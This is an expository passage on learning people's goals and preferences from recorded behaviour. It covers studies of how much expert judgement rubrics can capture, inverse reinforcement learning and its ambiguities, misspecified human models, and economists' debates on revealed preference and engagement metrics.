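Many skilled judgements, such as deciding which short story is gripping, lack the clear test of success that flying has. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest study of how much of such judgement people can put into words. It uses 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from existing records of, for example, editors choosing articles for a homepage, conferences accepting papers and readers voting for jokes.

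The researchers set up 42 tasks in which a model reads a text and predicts how people judged it. They compared three approaches:

- Programs run fixed checks, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- Written rubrics add criteria that a language model can score, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles.
- A language model with 8 billion parameters trains directly on the texts and the judgements.

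As with the ECG models, the score is the chance of ranking a preferred text above another, and guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the part of the trained model's success that the programs and rubrics together cannot match. As a share of that success, it is

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{rubrics}} - 0.5}{S_{\text{trained}} - 0.5}$$

where $S$ is the score. For readers' votes on stories on Reddit, the rubrics scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The gap is therefore $1 - 0.165/0.292$, or about 43%.

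Spangher and colleagues could calculate the gap for 28 of the 42 tasks. Averages over 19 of those tasks show how it varies by field:

| Field | Average articulability gap |
|---|---|
| Peer review | 39% |
| Fiction | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Software | 14% |
| Public comments on US federal rules | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

The gap also varies between tasks within a field, from 8% to 26% in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software. Specialist vocabulary doesn't explain the pattern, since mathematics had the most jargon and one of the smallest gaps, while fiction had the least jargon and one of the largest.

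The paper's introduction groups humour with fiction and peer review, as fields where rubrics capture 61% to 85% of what the trained model does, while its results call humour highly articulable, with a median of 85%. These descriptions are compatible because 85% is the top of the range, but humour's average gap is much closer to software's than to fiction's. Humour stands out because programs alone capture only about 30%, so people can describe what makes a joke work but can't easily check for it automatically. Some of the humour figures are also unstable. For one hashtag joke contest, where the trained model scored 0.732, two estimates of the best rubric score are 0.703 and 0.579, which give gaps of about 12% and about 66%.

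The researchers tried several ways to close the gaps. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the rubrics' score from 0.607 to 0.665. The researchers estimate that more criteria of the same kind would raise it only to 0.668. Better instructions to the model that applies the rubrics would add at most 0.05 on any task. Combining the scores in other ways made no difference.

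Adding criteria from other researchers' methods, and allowing for criteria that nobody had found, raised the estimated ceiling for the rubrics on the Reddit stories to 0.712. Across 13 tasks, the average gap fell from 38% to 21%, and for the BBC's most-read articles it disappeared. Part of the trained model's lead also came from accidental cues like those that mislead cloned drivers. Correcting for about 70 such cues lowered its score on the Reddit stories by 0.05. The 43% figure is therefore probably too high, though a substantial gap remains on several tasks.

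The gap also depends on how much data the model is trained on. On two tasks about which answers won a bounty on question-and-answer sites, a model trained on an eighth of the records had no clear advantage over the rubrics and the known accidental cues, but one trained on all the records had a small advantage. More data can teach a model regularities that the rubrics miss, although most of what the extra data taught was already in the rubrics.

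Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They reached that interpretation only by ruling out other explanations. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, and readers' votes were the hardest to put into words. This fits collective knowledge, but no experiment separated it from somatic knowledge. The study also didn't have experts in the field write rubrics for it, and such rubrics might capture more. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the maths tutors' guide did worse than the one GPT-4o drew from the exchanges.

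When the rubrics and the trained model disagreed about which paper in a group people had cited most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubrics. But both use only the text of the papers. In predicting which papers a conference would accept, the trained model scored 0.777, while the average recommendation of half of each paper's reviewers scored 0.881. The reviewers' judgement includes a good deal that the model didn't find in the text.

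### Skill that leaves little trace in the log

Some skill depends on things that the log doesn't record. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just opened a central control room, with screens showing data from all over the site. The company had less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been noticing problems as they walked around, from a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil, and they couldn't do this from the control room. A log of the screens and the operators' actions would also leave out these cues, so it might show an operator shutting down a pump while every reading was normal.

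The smell is a hidden confounder, like the customer's phone call, but it is harder to deal with because most remedies require somebody to know what the demonstrator responds to. An operator who feels that a pump is about to fail may not know whether the feeling comes from a sound, a smell or a vibration in the floor. The company could install microphones and gas detectors everywhere and use the learner to find out which readings matter. That might well work, but it is a much larger project than logging a control room.

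Relational knowledge can be missing too, and a learner may not realise it. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that worked on specialised software projects and could read every file in them. The agent solved 19.1% of its tasks at the first attempt, and still only about 23% when the researchers gave it all the existing code that a correct solution would depend on.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a system for finding relevant passages of text. The project had two conventions that nobody had written down:

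- The project puts each user's query into a standard template before converting it to numbers for comparison. The stored passages have to go into the same template, or the comparison works badly.
- The function has to register its language model in a shared directory. Otherwise, other parts of the program use a default model without giving any warning.

The agent followed neither convention. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. It never looked for the missing information, and its written reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the gap. This is worrying for the idea that learners can stop when they are unsure, because nothing in this task made the agent unsure.

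The researchers' remedy, also called PRAXIS, has the agent practise by rewriting an existing function whose body is hidden. PRAXIS shows the agent where its version gives different results from the original, and the agent revises its version and writes notes on what it learned. The system displays those notes automatically whenever the agent works on related code, because an agent won't search for knowledge it doesn't know it lacks. PRAXIS solved 16.7% more tasks than the best competing method.

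Jiang and colleagues say that this sort of knowledge exists only in developers' minds, but their results suggest that at least some of it doesn't, because the agent recovered it by practising against working code. In Collins's terms, the two conventions are relational, since a developer could have written them down in two sentences. The existing code recorded the practice, but reading it wasn't enough. As with DAgger, the agent learned more from making its own mistakes and seeing the right answer.

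This kind of practice may not recover the reasons for a design. Shaw reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to work out how programs were organised. The tools were good at finding the modules and their connections but largely failed to recover the designers' ideas behind that structure. Many different ideas could have produced the same code.

Collective knowledge is the hardest to assess. Language models have clearly learned some of it from written records, since they can usually tell what an incomplete request means. But *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found that, for 65 concepts, explaining the concept to language models in words stopped helping beyond a certain point. Examples given by models conveyed no more than stated rules did, which suggests that those models lacked the knowledge themselves.

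Some customs also change when they are copied. Spangher and colleagues use an example from Collins and Martin Kusch, writing a genuine love letter. A program trained on thousands of love letters can learn the usual phrases, but those phrases stop seeming genuine once everybody uses them.

Even written rules depend on shared practice. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. They disagreed less after reviewing one another's work, but adding rules did not help. A model trained to imitate the inspectors using a log from before the reviews would reproduce their disagreements.

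## Can a person's goals be worked out from behaviour alone?

Each difficulty so far has come from missing information, such as a situation that never arose, an unrecorded phone call or a smell that no sensor picked up. Suppose the shop could fill every gap by giving a learner unlimited computing speed and a table of what the refund clerk would do after any sequence of screens, calls and remarks, including sequences that will never occur. The learner could predict every click, but it might still be unable to work out what the clerk wants.

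In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed this question as the "easy goal inference problem". He called it easy because it sets aside the practical obstacles of collecting data and computing with it, leaving only the task of finding some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought the problem was wide open and would still be very hard for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

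### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer starts with the policy and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000.

The learner needs to know how the environment responds to each action. It also needs an assumption about the person's planner, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns goals into actions. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action available, but then a single slip of the mouse would rule out the clerk's true goal. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality), where people can take any action but are more likely to take better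 ones:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

$R$ is the reward function and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best action.

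The learner tries out a reward function, computes $Q$ and checks how probable the first formula makes the recorded actions. It then adjusts the reward function to make them more probable. Take the screen on which the clerk approved 90 requests out of 100, refused 6 and escalated 4. The formula fits these figures exactly when

$$\beta\,[Q(\text{approve}) - Q(\text{refuse})] = \ln\tfrac{90}{6} \approx 2.7, \qquad \beta\,[Q(\text{approve}) - Q(\text{escalate})] = \ln\tfrac{90}{4} \approx 3.1.$$

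Suppose a clerk approves 94 of 100 requests and refuses six. Behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions, would reproduce the six refusals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from those actions, treats the refusals as mistakes, whether or not the clerk had reasons for them. A system that pursues the inferred goal therefore approves all 100 requests.

The equations don't determine $\beta$. The same behaviour could come from a clerk with $\beta = 1$ who values approving 2.7 units more than refusing, or from a steadier clerk with $\beta = 10$ who values it 0.27 units more. This particular ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best.

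Ng and Russell recognised a more serious ambiguity, because many different reward functions can lead to the same policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. In a less trivial case, a clerk who approves every cheap claim may care about customers or may just want to clear the queue. More varied data can help distinguish these goals. In a shop where approving takes longer than refusing, a clerk who just wanted to clear the queue would refuse the claims instead. Later research showed that if people always acted optimally, watching them in every possible environment would remove all the ambiguity that matters.

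### Any goal fits some planner

People don't always act optimally, and this creates an ambiguity that observing more environments may not remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

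Three readings of the refund clerk show how bad this is. Each fits the complete table of the clerk's behaviour:

- The clerk has no goals at all. The reward is zero for everything, and the planner simply produces the clicks in the table.
- The clerk's goal is to do exactly what the clerk did. Each click in the table earns a reward of 1 and any other click earns 0, and the planner picks whatever earns the most at that moment. The clerk is then perfectly rational, and even the slips of the mouse were intended.
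- The clerk has the opposite goal and always pursues it badly. Each click in the table earns −1 and any other click earns 0, but the planner always picks the worst option. The clerk wanted to press some other button every time and never managed it.

All three readings predict every future click perfectly, but they imply different actions for a system meant to help the clerk. On the first reading, it doesn't matter what the system does. On the second, it should copy the clerk, including the clerk's mistakes. On the third, it should do anything except what the clerk would have done.

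One sensible explanation of the clicks is that the clerk wants to refund honest customers and is fairly good at it. The clicks are equally consistent with a clerk who wants to cheat honest customers but is so bad at it that they keep getting their money. Observing the clerk in more environments doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the action unchanged in every one of them.

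Caution can't fully protect a system either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, for any policy, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes that policy fall short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst policy would. For example, suppose one button is worth 1 and another is worth −1, but the behaviour doesn't show which. A system that chooses by tossing a coin falls short of the best choice by 1 on average, which is half the shortfall from always pressing the wrong button.

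### Why simpler explanations do not help

The three readings look absurd, and an obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Scientists do this all the time, since any set of data is consistent with endless theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

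1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to generate the whole table. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the table itself.
2. Each of the three absurd readings can be built from the table with a few extra lines of code, such as "ignore the reward and return this table".
3. The absurd readings are therefore within a few lines of the simplest explanation possible.
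4. Reversing the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed version of a sensible reading is about as simple as the original.

They also argue that a sensible reading is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number influences how much people will then pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every bias like this. These details can't be determined from the table of behaviour, and judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person.

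Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part as a conjecture, but the problem in step 4 doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible reading were the simplest of all, a preference for simplicity would hardly favour it over its exact opposite.

The argument depends on which language the programs are written in. Somebody could design a language in which the one-character program "0" produces the sensible reading and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Switching from one language to another changes each program's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as you like, depending on the two languages. In most scientific problems, enough data eventually outweighs this kind of advantage, because the wrong theories make wrong predictions. The competing readings of the clerk make identical predictions, so more data can't outweigh it.

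Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can express operations like finding the largest number or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, though "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition. Simplicity might still work in a language built around human psychology, where "wants to help customers" is short and "wants to cheat customers but always fails" is long. But the designer of such a language would already need to know a lot about what people want and how they go wrong, which is the knowledge simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

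### Which actions were mistakes?

The choice of reading doesn't matter for a system that only has to copy the clerk, since every reading predicts the same clicks. It matters when the system is supposed to do better than the clerk. Christiano points out that machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person, the system needs a model of their mistakes, so that it can leave those out and keep the rest. Accuracy can't be used to select that model, because a model that treats the clerk's six refusals as slips can predict them just as well as one that treats them as good judgement.

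Christiano expects simple models of error to be good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where the goal is fairly obvious and most deviations from it are small errors. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that writing down how people depart from rationality would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour. Brain science might not help either. If researchers found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals.

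### How much harm does a wrong planner do?

In practice, researchers assume a planner and accept that it will be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much the error matters, starting with the best case, where the assumption is exactly right and data is unlimited. If people are noisily rational, their behaviour determines the reward function well enough to rank every possible policy in the environment where they were observed. If they are perfectly rational, it reveals the best policies but usually not how the others rank. Noisy behaviour reveals more because occasional mistakes show how close the options were.

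For a system that will work in that same environment, the remaining ambiguity does no harm. It can do a great deal of harm elsewhere. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and the clerk's clicks show that approving a claim is worth 1 unit on average. These two readings both fit:

| | Approving an honest claim | Approving a false claim | Average, 10% false | Average, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk dislikes fraud | 2 | −8 | 1 | −1 |
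| Clerk enjoys fraud | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

If the share of false claims rises to 30%, the system should stop approving these claims under the first reading, but should approve them more readily than before under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in how the environment responds can make the inferred reward function as wrong as their measure allows. This is less surprising when rewards can be very large. Suppose a clerk gains 890 units from approving an honest claim and loses 8,000 from approving a false one. If 10% of claims are false, the clerk gains an average of 1 unit per approval. If 10.1% are false, the clerk loses an average of about 8. Few people would think a clerk has such extreme values, so this is a worst case. A learner could avoid it by favouring moderate rewards, but that would be another assumption about what the clerk wants.

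Small changes in patience can have the same effect. A clerk might gain 900 units of reward immediately for escalating a request and lose 1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain and loss cancel exactly, so the clerk's behaviour can't show whether the reward function includes them. With a factor of 0.91, they amount to a penalty of 10 for every escalation. Skalse and Abate show that the standard methods can therefore go badly wrong if they use a slightly incorrect discount factor or a slightly incorrect model of how the environment responds to actions.

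Other wrong assumptions do less damage. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, however careless they are. It fails when people consistently make the same mistake. For example, if a clerk usually refuses doubtful claims rather than escalating them, because she wrongly believes that managers reject all escalated claims, the learner will conclude that she wants to refuse them. Assuming perfect rationality is worse still, since Skalse and Abate find that this assumption tolerates no form of error in the planner.

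Simulations suggest that a wrong assumption about how people plan often harms inference more than their irrationality does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared inference using the correct planner with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did much more harm than switching from one kind of irrational person to another. In one example, somebody who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward because they cannot see a bigger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the big one. A learner that modelled the person as short-sighted wouldn't make this mistake.

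Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove a bad worst case. When actions are continuous, then for any set of recordings there is a possible demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model but whose true reward function is very different from the one it infers. But that demonstrator has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition they prove that the error stays in proportion to the mistake in the model:

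$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D(\pi^*, \tilde\pi)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate of them. $D$ measures the average difference between the person's action probabilities and the model's across the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which requires roughly that if somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never shifts them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that violate this condition, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

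The researchers tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played it, and many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a clone on everyone's flights combined to represent the human player. They then changed the learner's assumption about how the player plans, step by step, from near-perfect play towards the clone's behaviour. The learner's estimate of the pad's location improved as the assumption became more accurate, and small errors in the assumption never led to a terrible estimate.

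Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, when there is rarely only one, and that two reward functions can have similar numbers but lead to very different behaviour. This explains how both sets of proofs can be correct. In the landing game, the learner knew that the player wanted to reach a pad and had to estimate only its position. Its set of possible goals included none with huge rewards and penalties that cancel each other out, so it couldn't infer one. The experiment is good evidence that inference can be stable when the possible goals have already been narrowed down, but that narrowing came from how the researchers set up the problem, not from the recordings.

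### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Knowing someone's goal may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new environment, because actions also depend on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what an observer can predict under generous assumptions. It assumes that the observer sees the agent's decisions and how well each one turned out by the agent's own standard. It also assumes that the agent always picks what it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The paper is about AI systems, but its proofs don't depend on how the agent thinks, so they also apply to a person who meets these conditions.

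One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects the result. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A works for 20 of those 40, and B works for all 40. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

The data doesn't settle which treatment is better with the drug, even though B looks like the obvious choice. The other 60 patients had a different blood pressure, and the data doesn't show how they would respond if a drug changed it. Something else about them, such as their fitness, may have affected both their blood pressure and how well the treatment works. With the drug, A could work for between 20 and 80 patients out of 100, and B for between 40 and 100. The system could believe that A would work for 20 and B for 80, or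 that A would work for 80 and B for 40, and either belief would fit all the data. The observer can't tell which one the system holds, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

An observer can rule out treatment A when the worst case for B is better than the best case for A:

$$P_B(z, \text{works}) \;>\; P_A(z, \text{works}) + 1 - P_A(z)$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities observed under each treatment, and $z$ is the blood pressure level that the drug produces. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6, so the condition fails. If more than two thirds of patients had already been at that level, with the same success rates for each treatment there, the condition would hold and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to what a system will do under conditions that were already common during recording,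 which fits what happens with cloned policies.

At least when the goal is known, Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, particularly if some of those environments involved experiments on the thing that is about to change. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out either treatment. The same is true if the observer can't see the agent's real goal and knows nothing about how it relates to the results on record. If the goal and the results are closely related, the observer can still calculate limits, but they are wider.

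### Learning the planner from data

A learner could try to learn a person's planner instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the appeal of this approach with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner with the wrong model of bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

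Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues couldn't learn the planner without any assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, then tried two ways of adding the missing information. In the first, they gave the learner 7,000 tasks with known goals. It learned the planner from these, then inferred the goals in 1,000 other tasks. In the second, they gave it no goals. It started with a planner trained to imitate perfectly rational agents, then adjusted that planner and its estimates of the goals together.

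The tests used simulated people in small mazes with rewards on some squares. Some of these people were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, over-confident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a system would earn for the person by pursuing the inferred goal. They also measured how well the learner predicted what the person would do in new mazes.

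| How the learner got its planner | Reward earned, average of all 12 types | Actions predicted, perfectly rational type |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Started near rational, then learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem experimentally. With no starting point, the learner was the best of the five at predicting behaviour, but the goals it inferred were almost useless.

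The other rows are more encouraging, since both kinds of learning beat both fixed assumptions on average. The researchers were cautious about this result because their neural network planner was imprecise. With a perfectly rational person, an exact planning program earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 88.5%. The researchers also tested only simulated people, whose biases were simpler than real people's.

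Later work removed much of the technical difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. Each training example pairs behaviour with the goal behind it. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, so a person could point at an object instead of picking it up. This method came close to the maximum possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The researchers also prove that, with enough data, no other method can do better on average.

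That guarantee holds only if the behaviour is of the same kind in training and in use. The method could do well with limited data, except on one kind of robot task, but it needs some examples where somebody already knows the goal. A shop could get these by running practice sessions, telling its clerks what to aim for and recording what they do. The recordings would show how clerks pursue the goals they are given in practice, but clerks might make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals on a busy afternoon. Shah and colleagues think people probably do have different biases in different tasks.

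### Assumptions that people share

People routinely work out one another's goals, and often agree about them. Almost nobody would think the student with the late paper wanted to miss the deadline. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers, so people must rely on assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

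Language models are a possible source of knowledge about people's reasons, since they train on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they and others did. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. A standard preference model does not favour the first explanation, because it treats every difference between the options as equally likely to matter. A language model asked to explain the choice will usually give a sensible reason.

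Their method transfers this knowledge to the preference model:

1. A language model looks at many pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It groups the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and a program finds the direction that best matches those scores among the 4,096 numbers that represent each option.
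4. The preference model then learns what a person wants only in terms of these dimensions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The preference model predicted unseen choices more accurately with these dimensions than with random ones. In some versions, participants could read and correct what the model had inferred from each choice. Their corrections could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

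This is a promising way to rule out silly explanations, but it addresses only half of the problem. The language model supplies a list of things people might care about. The preference model still assumes noisy rationality, in the form

$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}},$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the values of the two options to the person. If somebody consistently chooses films they later regret, the model will infer that they like those films. Better predictions don't show that it has found people's goals either, since Shah and colleagues' best predictor inferred the worst ones. The participants' approval is more relevant evidence, but it came from asking them and not from their behaviour.

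A language model could plausibly also suggest which choices were mistakes, since its training data includes many accounts of people who misjudged how long something would take. But its assumptions would be those of the people who wrote the accounts, and not everyone shares them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

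## Do recorded choices show what people want?

Developers usually infer people's goals from their behaviour by assuming that people choose what they want. The noisy rationality model, for example, treats every departure from the best option as random error. A learner has to make some assumption about how goals lead to actions, but this one is often false of real people.

Economists call the assumption that choices show what people want "revealed preference". *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of the term. It can mean a research programme that builds models of demand from choices, or the view that choices are the only evidence economists should use. In its strongest version, it means that a preference is just a pattern of choices. A developer who trains only on a log doesn't have to believe the strongest version, but is acting as if choices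 were the only evidence there is.

### Commitment, rules and habit

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

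The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of what Sen calls sympathy, where another person's pleasure adds to your own. His annoyance suggests that he would instead have acted out of commitment, taking the small apple because grabbing the large one is rude, although he would have enjoyed the large one more. The recorded choice is the same either way. A learner that assumes people choose what they want, and watches him take the small apple ten times, will wrongly conclude that he prefers small apples and start bringing him those.

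*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's view that a choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", so people may weigh more than their own welfare. If a boy takes the small apple, perhaps out of manners, an economist can still say that he prefers it, all things considered. This preserves the theory that choices reveal preferences by letting "prefer" cover whatever makes a person choose. But it doesn't much help a system learning from the boy's choice, because to serve him when he is alone, the system needs to know how much of the choice was taste and how much was manners.

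Rules can also make a refund clerk's decisions differ from what the clerk wants. A clerk may refuse a request that arrives on day 31 of a 30-day window while thinking that the customer deserves the money. If the shop extends the window to 60 days, the clerk will happily approve such requests. A learner that attributed the earlier refusals to a dislike of late claims will still favour refusing them.

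*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard reward functions can't easily represent some commitments. Such a function scores an action by the situation in which the person takes it. If a manager promised a customer a refund last week, approving it today is right because of the promise, but the manager's screen looks the same as it would without one. Developers can add a field for promises, but only if they think of promises in advance.

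Some choices do not reflect a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better, without thinking they are equal. They still have to choose, and the log records their choice like any other. Habit can also produce choices that no longer reflect a judgement. A clerk who has escalated every laptop claim since a fraud three years ago may have no current view on whether this is worthwhile.

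### Why trust choices over statements?

Economists have reasons to distrust the obvious alternative, which is asking people what they want. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) defends relying on choices while taking the evidence of human irrationality seriously. He starts from the fact that experience is private. Only Norma, the person in his examples, knows what a pear tastes like to her, and it is her life, so there is a strong presumption in favour of her judgement.

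He argues that research on biases doesn't overturn this presumption because it mostly concerns indirect judgements, which are about what an option will lead to. For example, Norma likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears. A red box holds apples and a yellow one holds pears, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas and takes it. She misjudged what the box held, but her direct judgement about the fruit itself is fine, and she would have shown it by taking the apples if the boxes had been open.

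Bernheim would therefore set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding and defer to the rest, even when they conflict. If somebody will sell an object for $3 when asked one way and $5 when asked another, and neither answer rests on a misunderstanding, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. One option counts as clearly better than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. This rule is so cautious that, on the screen where the clerk approved 90 requests, refused 6 and escalated 4, it gives no ranking unless somebody can show that some of those clicks rested on a misunderstanding.

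Bernheim also doubts that people have a finished ranking of their preferences. They probably weigh the different aspects of an experience only when something requires it, such as a choice or a survey question. If he is right, answering a survey is another act of weighing, done for a different purpose and usually with nothing at stake, so the answer doesn't reveal a true preference behind a choice. This seems the best argument for preferring choices to statements. He still treats what people say as evidence of what they would choose if they were properly informed.

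One defence of inferring preferences from choices depends on knowing what people believed when they chose. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. A forecast that Sam will want more wasabi will probably fail. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must take some account of how people see their options, but argues that the method is still defensible. Beck thinks the recent defences fail. Both agree that people's beliefs about their options matter, and for anyone training on a log this is more important than the dispute, because a list of clicks doesn't record what the user thought each click would do.

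### What does time on a platform measure?

Bernheim's approach is hardest to apply when people know exactly what they are getting and regret it anyway. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach, but the host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it.

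Their model applies this to an online platform that honestly wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and views items one after another:

- An item is worth $v$ on average while the considered side still wants to be there. Viewing it costs 1, which is what the time is worth elsewhere.
- After each item, the considered side wants to continue with probability $q$.
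- With probability $p$, an item is so "moreish" that the impulsive side moves on to the next one before the considered side can decide to leave.

A session then has a wanted part, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts $p/(1-p)$ items and brings only the cost. On average,

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

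If the benefit would be negative, the considered side keeps the user away from the platform altogether. Taking $v = 2$ gives these results:

| Content | Average session length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moreish ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0$) | 10 items | 10 |
| Half the items moreish ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.5$) | 11 items | 9 |
| Most items moreish ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.9$) | 19 items | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still ($q = 0.9$, $p = 10/11$) | 20 items | 0 |
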